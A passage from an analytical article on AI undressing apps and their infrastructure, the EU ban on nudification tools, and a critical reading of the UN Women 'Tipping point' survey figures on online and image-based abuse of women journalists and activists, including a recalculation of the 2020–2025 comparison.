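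Later research supports her interest in infrastructure but suggests that it is less decentralised than she describes. Cloudflare delivers and protects 104 of the 181 sites that ISD surveyed, and about three quarters of the sites depend on Cloudflare or the hosting company Vercel. ISD says there is no suggestion that the infrastructure companies know what they are supporting. In the 2025 sample, Mantzarlis found that 53 of 85 sites let users sign in through Google. A few companies could therefore disrupt much of the trade, which makes enforcement look more feasible than Williams allows. The disruption might not last, since operators can quickly switch providers. According to Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, many of these apps are little more than wrappers around open-source research code, so a new one is easy to build.

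Blocking payments has similar limits. Gibson and colleagues note that researchers once stopped a spam network by identifying the three banks that processed its profits. But 17 of the 20 undressing sites in Gibson's study accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else.

App stores may have more influence. Daffalla and colleagues found that 80 percent of the face-swap apps they tested on Apple's store allowed nude images without restriction, compared with 59 percent on Google's. This may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no such specific rule. If so, the rule helps, but most of the Android apps tested still allowed nude images without restriction.

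The European Union has gone further than requiring takedowns by banning the tools themselves. From December 2, 2026, companies may not sell or operate AI systems there that generate nonconsensual intimate images, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen says, much as Williams does, that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough". The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

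Mantzarlis reports that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. Indicator tested ten sites with an AI-generated photo of a person who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Indicator would not use a picture of a real woman who had not consented, so the test could not establish whether the sites would have blocked one. Indicator suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or set up a legal way to test them with real pictures that people have donated.

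## The UN Women surveys of online violence against women in public life

For UN Women, Williams and five co-authors surveyed women in public life about what had happened to them online, whereas her legal articles examined statutes and her app study examined sellers. They published the results in two short briefs, both called *Tipping point*, in December 2025 and April 2026. Julie Posetti led the research, and the other co-authors are Lea Hellmueller, Pauline Renaud, Nabeelah Shabbir and Nermine Aboulez. Williams is listed third on the December brief and second on the April brief, which focuses on image-based abuse. The authors don't state who did which part of the work, so the findings should be credited to the whole team.

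### How the team found its respondents

Both briefs use the same survey, which ran from August 27 to November 13, 2025, in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. The team used purposive sampling, in which researchers seek out a particular kind of person, and snowballing, in which participants pass the survey on to others. To keep out fake responses, the team sent the survey through the trusted networks of UN Women, the International Center for Journalists, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and their partners.

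This produced 1,588 valid responses. Posetti and colleagues analysed answers from the 874 people who had answered all the key questions, including 641 women, from 119 countries. That is about five women per country, too few to compare countries. The analysis also leaves out 45 percent of respondents. The published rates are too high, even for the people the survey reached, if women with little abuse to report were more likely to give up on a survey of 50 questions, but too low if the questions drove away women who found them distressing.

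Some news reports gave a sample ten times too large. Keaten (2025), in *New report shows rise in violence against women journalists and activists* for the Associated Press, reported more than 6,900 respondents, and Blackburn (2025) repeated the number in *UN agency reports rise in violence against women journalists and activists* for Euronews. Down To Earth's *Seven in ten women rights defenders and journalists face online abuse* gave more than 6,400. That figure probably comes from misreading the December brief, where the footnote mark 3 directly follows "over 640" and looks like a fourth digit. The press release, which appears in UN Türkiye's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* (2025), gave no sample size, so reporters could not have used it to check either number.

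### Results by profession

The table gives the main results from both briefs, as percentages of the women who answered each question.

| Experience reported | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of work | 70 | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| AI-assisted online violence | 24 | 19 | 28 | 30 |
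| Nonconsensual sharing of personal images | 12 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images or video | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Unwanted sexual advances by private message | 27 | 24 | 33 | 40 |
| Diagnosis of or treatment for anxiety or depression | 24 | 25 | 26 | 39 |
| Diagnosis of or treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder | 13 | 13 | 15 | 22 |
| Self-censorship on social media | 41 | 45 | 43 | 50 |
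| Self-censorship at work | 19 | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Report to the police | 25 | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| Legal action | 15 | 14 | 19 | 16 |

A woman could select more than one profession, so the groups overlap. This helps explain how 70 percent of all the women could report online violence when the figure for every profession is higher. Women with several public roles count in more than one group, and they seem to have experienced more abuse.

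Writers and other public communicators, who include influencers on human rights issues, have the highest figures in most rows. But the survey included only about 124 of them, and the 10 percent figure for deepfakes represents 12 women. The gap between them and the human rights defenders is too small to mean much.

The 70 percent figure comes from a single broad question about "online violence". Surveys of sexual violence find more of it when they ask about specific acts, according to WHO's *New brief highlights gaps and recommendations for improving violence data on women* (2026), because some women come to regard certain acts as normal. If the same is true online, some respondents who answered no had experienced acts the researchers would have counted as online violence.

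### What the figures on images and AI measure

Both image figures in the April brief cover more than nonconsensual intimate imagery. The 12 percent covers personal images of any kind, "including those of a sexual or intimate nature", so a stolen family photo would count. The 6 percent, roughly 40 women, covers manipulated pictures and video as well as deepfakes, and the images need not be sexual. The number of women in the sample who appeared in an intimate deepfake could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 40.

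Posetti and colleagues write that such abuse was thought relatively rare a few years ago and is now a significant part of online violence. Posetti and Williams (2026) go further in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis*, an article for the British news site The Nerve (not the lab of the same name where they work), and call it "a defining feature of the digital landscape for women in public life". Six percent is a lot of women for abuse this severe, but it hardly makes the abuse a defining feature, and the briefs contain no earlier figure to show a rise. Deepfake pornography was also already familiar in this field, as Posetti (2020) listed it in *Online Violence* among the typical tactics of smear campaigns against women journalists. The growth in visits to undressing sites is better evidence of a trend than anything in the survey.

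Far more women reported AI-assisted violence than deepfakes. The 24 percent who reported it are about 133 of the 558 women who answered that question, and at least 90 of those 133 must have meant something other than a fake or altered picture. The briefs don't break this down, but it could include abusive messages written by a chatbot or posted by automated accounts. The press release illustrated the figure with "deepfake imagery and manipulated content", so the figure is easy to mistake for a count of deepfake victims.

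The survey asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any of the abuse had involved AI. Respondents could answer yes, no or prefer not to say, but they could not answer that they didn't know. A woman who sees a naked picture of herself usually knows whether she posed for it, but she may not know whether a fake was made with an undressing app or by hand in an image editor. She is even less likely to know whether a person or an AI wrote an anonymous threat. The 24 percent is therefore the share of women who believed AI was involved, and the true share could be higher or lower.

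### Health and self-censorship

Self-reports are stronger evidence about health, because a woman is likely to know about her own diagnosis. Of the 626 women who answered, about 153 said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression that they connected with online violence. About 80 said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder. The connection is still each woman's own judgement. For a journalist who has covered a war, or an activist who has been in prison, the condition may have several causes. The survey also had no comparison group of women who had not experienced online abuse.

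The April brief does not give health results separately for women who had suffered image-based abuse, so it does not fill the gap in research on victims that Williams noted in 2023. Only about 40 women reported deepfakes or manipulated images, probably too few for separate results to have filled that gap.

Each woman is the best source on why she censors herself. One respondent, an Indian journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the "relentless pressure". She said she was living on rice porridge because she was out of work. Her answer shows how the results in separate rows of the table can be linked, with abuse damaging a woman's health, then her work and finally her income.

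### What happened at the police station

About 160 women had reported online violence to the police, and only one in ten said that charges had followed. Twenty-seven percent found that police were reluctant or refused to investigate. Twenty-four percent felt that officers blamed them, for example by asking what they had done to trigger the abuse. The same share said police made them feel responsible for protecting themselves by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects, taking a less visible role or taking leave from work.

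The team suggests that few cases lead to charges because police lack technical skills, technology companies don't cooperate and officers regard "virtual" violence as trivial. The refusals support the last explanation, but they account for only part of the failures. Some cases may still have been open, and some of the abuse may not have been a crime where the woman lived. Fewer than 40 percent of countries have laws against cyber harassment or cyberstalking, according to World Bank research cited in UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026). A law doesn't guarantee an investigation. A French activist said in the survey that the authorities dismissed her complaint without investigating, even though she had assembled a solid file on a far-right campaign against her and a government minister had also reported the campaign to the prosecutor.

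These women may also be unusually willing to go to the police. Worldwide, only 7 percent of women who have experienced physical or sexual violence report it, according to UN Women research described in Global Issues' *Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (2026). The two figures concern different kinds of violence, but women who work as lawyers, activists and reporters probably know better than most how to make a complaint. Women with less knowledge or money may get even less help from the police than the respondents did.

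### Links between online abuse and offline attacks

Forty-one percent of the women said they had experienced offline abuse, harassment or attacks "in connection with online violence". The examples in the question range from physical assault and stalking to verbal harassment. The December brief gives no separate figure for each, so it does not show how many of the women were physically attacked.

A woman can reliably report that someone followed her or shouted at her, but it is harder for her to know whether an online post caused it. Sometimes the link is fairly clear, as when local right-wing activists confronted the relatives of an Indian environmental journalist after WhatsApp messages had branded her a traitor. In other cases, a critical article might have provoked the online abuse and the offline attack independently. Posetti and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty in the body of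 the December brief, where they describe the connection as one that respondents perceived, "as either correlation or causation". Their list of key findings uses the stronger phrase "offline harm triggered by online violence", which the survey answers cannot establish.

### The comparison with 2020

The team modelled its questions on a survey of journalists that UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists ran in late 2020. Over 900 people, including 714 women, took part in that survey, according to UNESCO's *Online violence Against Women Journalists* (2020). Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists* describes both surveys as studies for UN Women, but UNESCO commissioned the first. Posetti, Shabbir and Aboulez worked on the 2020 survey, but Williams's author notes don't mention it. Because the earlier survey covered only the media,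 the comparison between the two is limited to women journalists and media workers.

| Women journalists and media workers | 2020 | 2025 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of work | 73% | 75% | Not significant |
| Offline attacks linked to online violence | 20% of 596 | 42% of 353 | About 7.2, calculated from these figures |
| Self-censorship on social media | 30% of 714 | 45% of 351 | 4.9 |
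| Report to the police | 11% of 714 | 22% of 348 | 4.9 |
| Legal action | 8% of 714 | 14% of 345 | 3.9 as published, but about 2.9 when recalculated |

The last column comes from a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two percentages with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. For self-censorship, about 214 of the 714 women said yes in 2020 and 159 of the 351 in 2025. Together that is 373 of 1,065, or 35 percent. If the true rate had been 35 percent in both years, the typical chance difference between two random samples of these sizes (the standard error) would be:

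√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/714 + 1/351)) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The actual difference is 15.3 points (45.3 minus 30), and dividing it by 3.1 gives a z of about 4.9. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a million tries. The same calculation reproduces the published result for police reports but not for legal action. The increase in legal action is still significant, but less strongly than the brief indicates.

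Neither survey drew a random sample of women journalists, although the z-test assumes that both did. Posetti, Harrison and Waisbord (2020), in *Online attacks on female journalists are increasingly spilling into the 'real world'*, called the earlier results "non-generalisable" because participants had selected themselves. The team gives the same warning about the 2025 results but adds that many of the patterns may apply more widely. The z-test cannot detect a change in who chose to answer. Suppose that 30 percent of women journalists censored themselves in both years, and that the 2020 survey reached a fair cross-section of them. If those who censored themselves were 1.9 times as likely as the others to answer in 2025, the survey would show a rise to 45 percent even though the true rate had not changed. Recruiting more women in the same way would increase z without reducing this error.

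The team also invited participants from the 2020 survey who had agreed to further research, so some women are probably in both samples, five years further into their careers by 2025. The statement "I have referred an instance / instances of online violence to the police" has no time limit, so a woman who made her first complaint in 2023 would change her answer from no to yes even if complaints were no more frequent than before. The question about offline attacks has the same problem. The question about self-censorship is less affected because it asks what women do now.

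The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence barely moved, from 73 to 75 percent, which suggests that the 2025 survey did not simply attract many more victims. This makes a real rise in self-censorship more plausible, but the survey could still have attracted women with worse experiences, since the question doesn't measure severity. The size of any rise is also uncertain, and Posetti and Williams were too confident when they wrote in their May 2026 article that "the chilling effect is verified".

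### The promised full report

In April 2026 the team announced that UN Women would next publish a comprehensive report on the survey. The report was to cover perpetrators, the role of technology companies, attacks that also target a woman's race, religion or sexual orientation, and recommendations for governments and industry. UN Women does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. In September, UN Women's page for the December brief by Posetti and colleagues listed only the April brief as a sequel, and in late October Columbia Journalism Review was still quoting the 42 percent figure from the first brief. It is not yet known whether Williams will be a co-author of the report.

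The team also promised to look more closely at the forms of AI-assisted violence, which could explain what most of the 133 women meant when they said AI had played a part.
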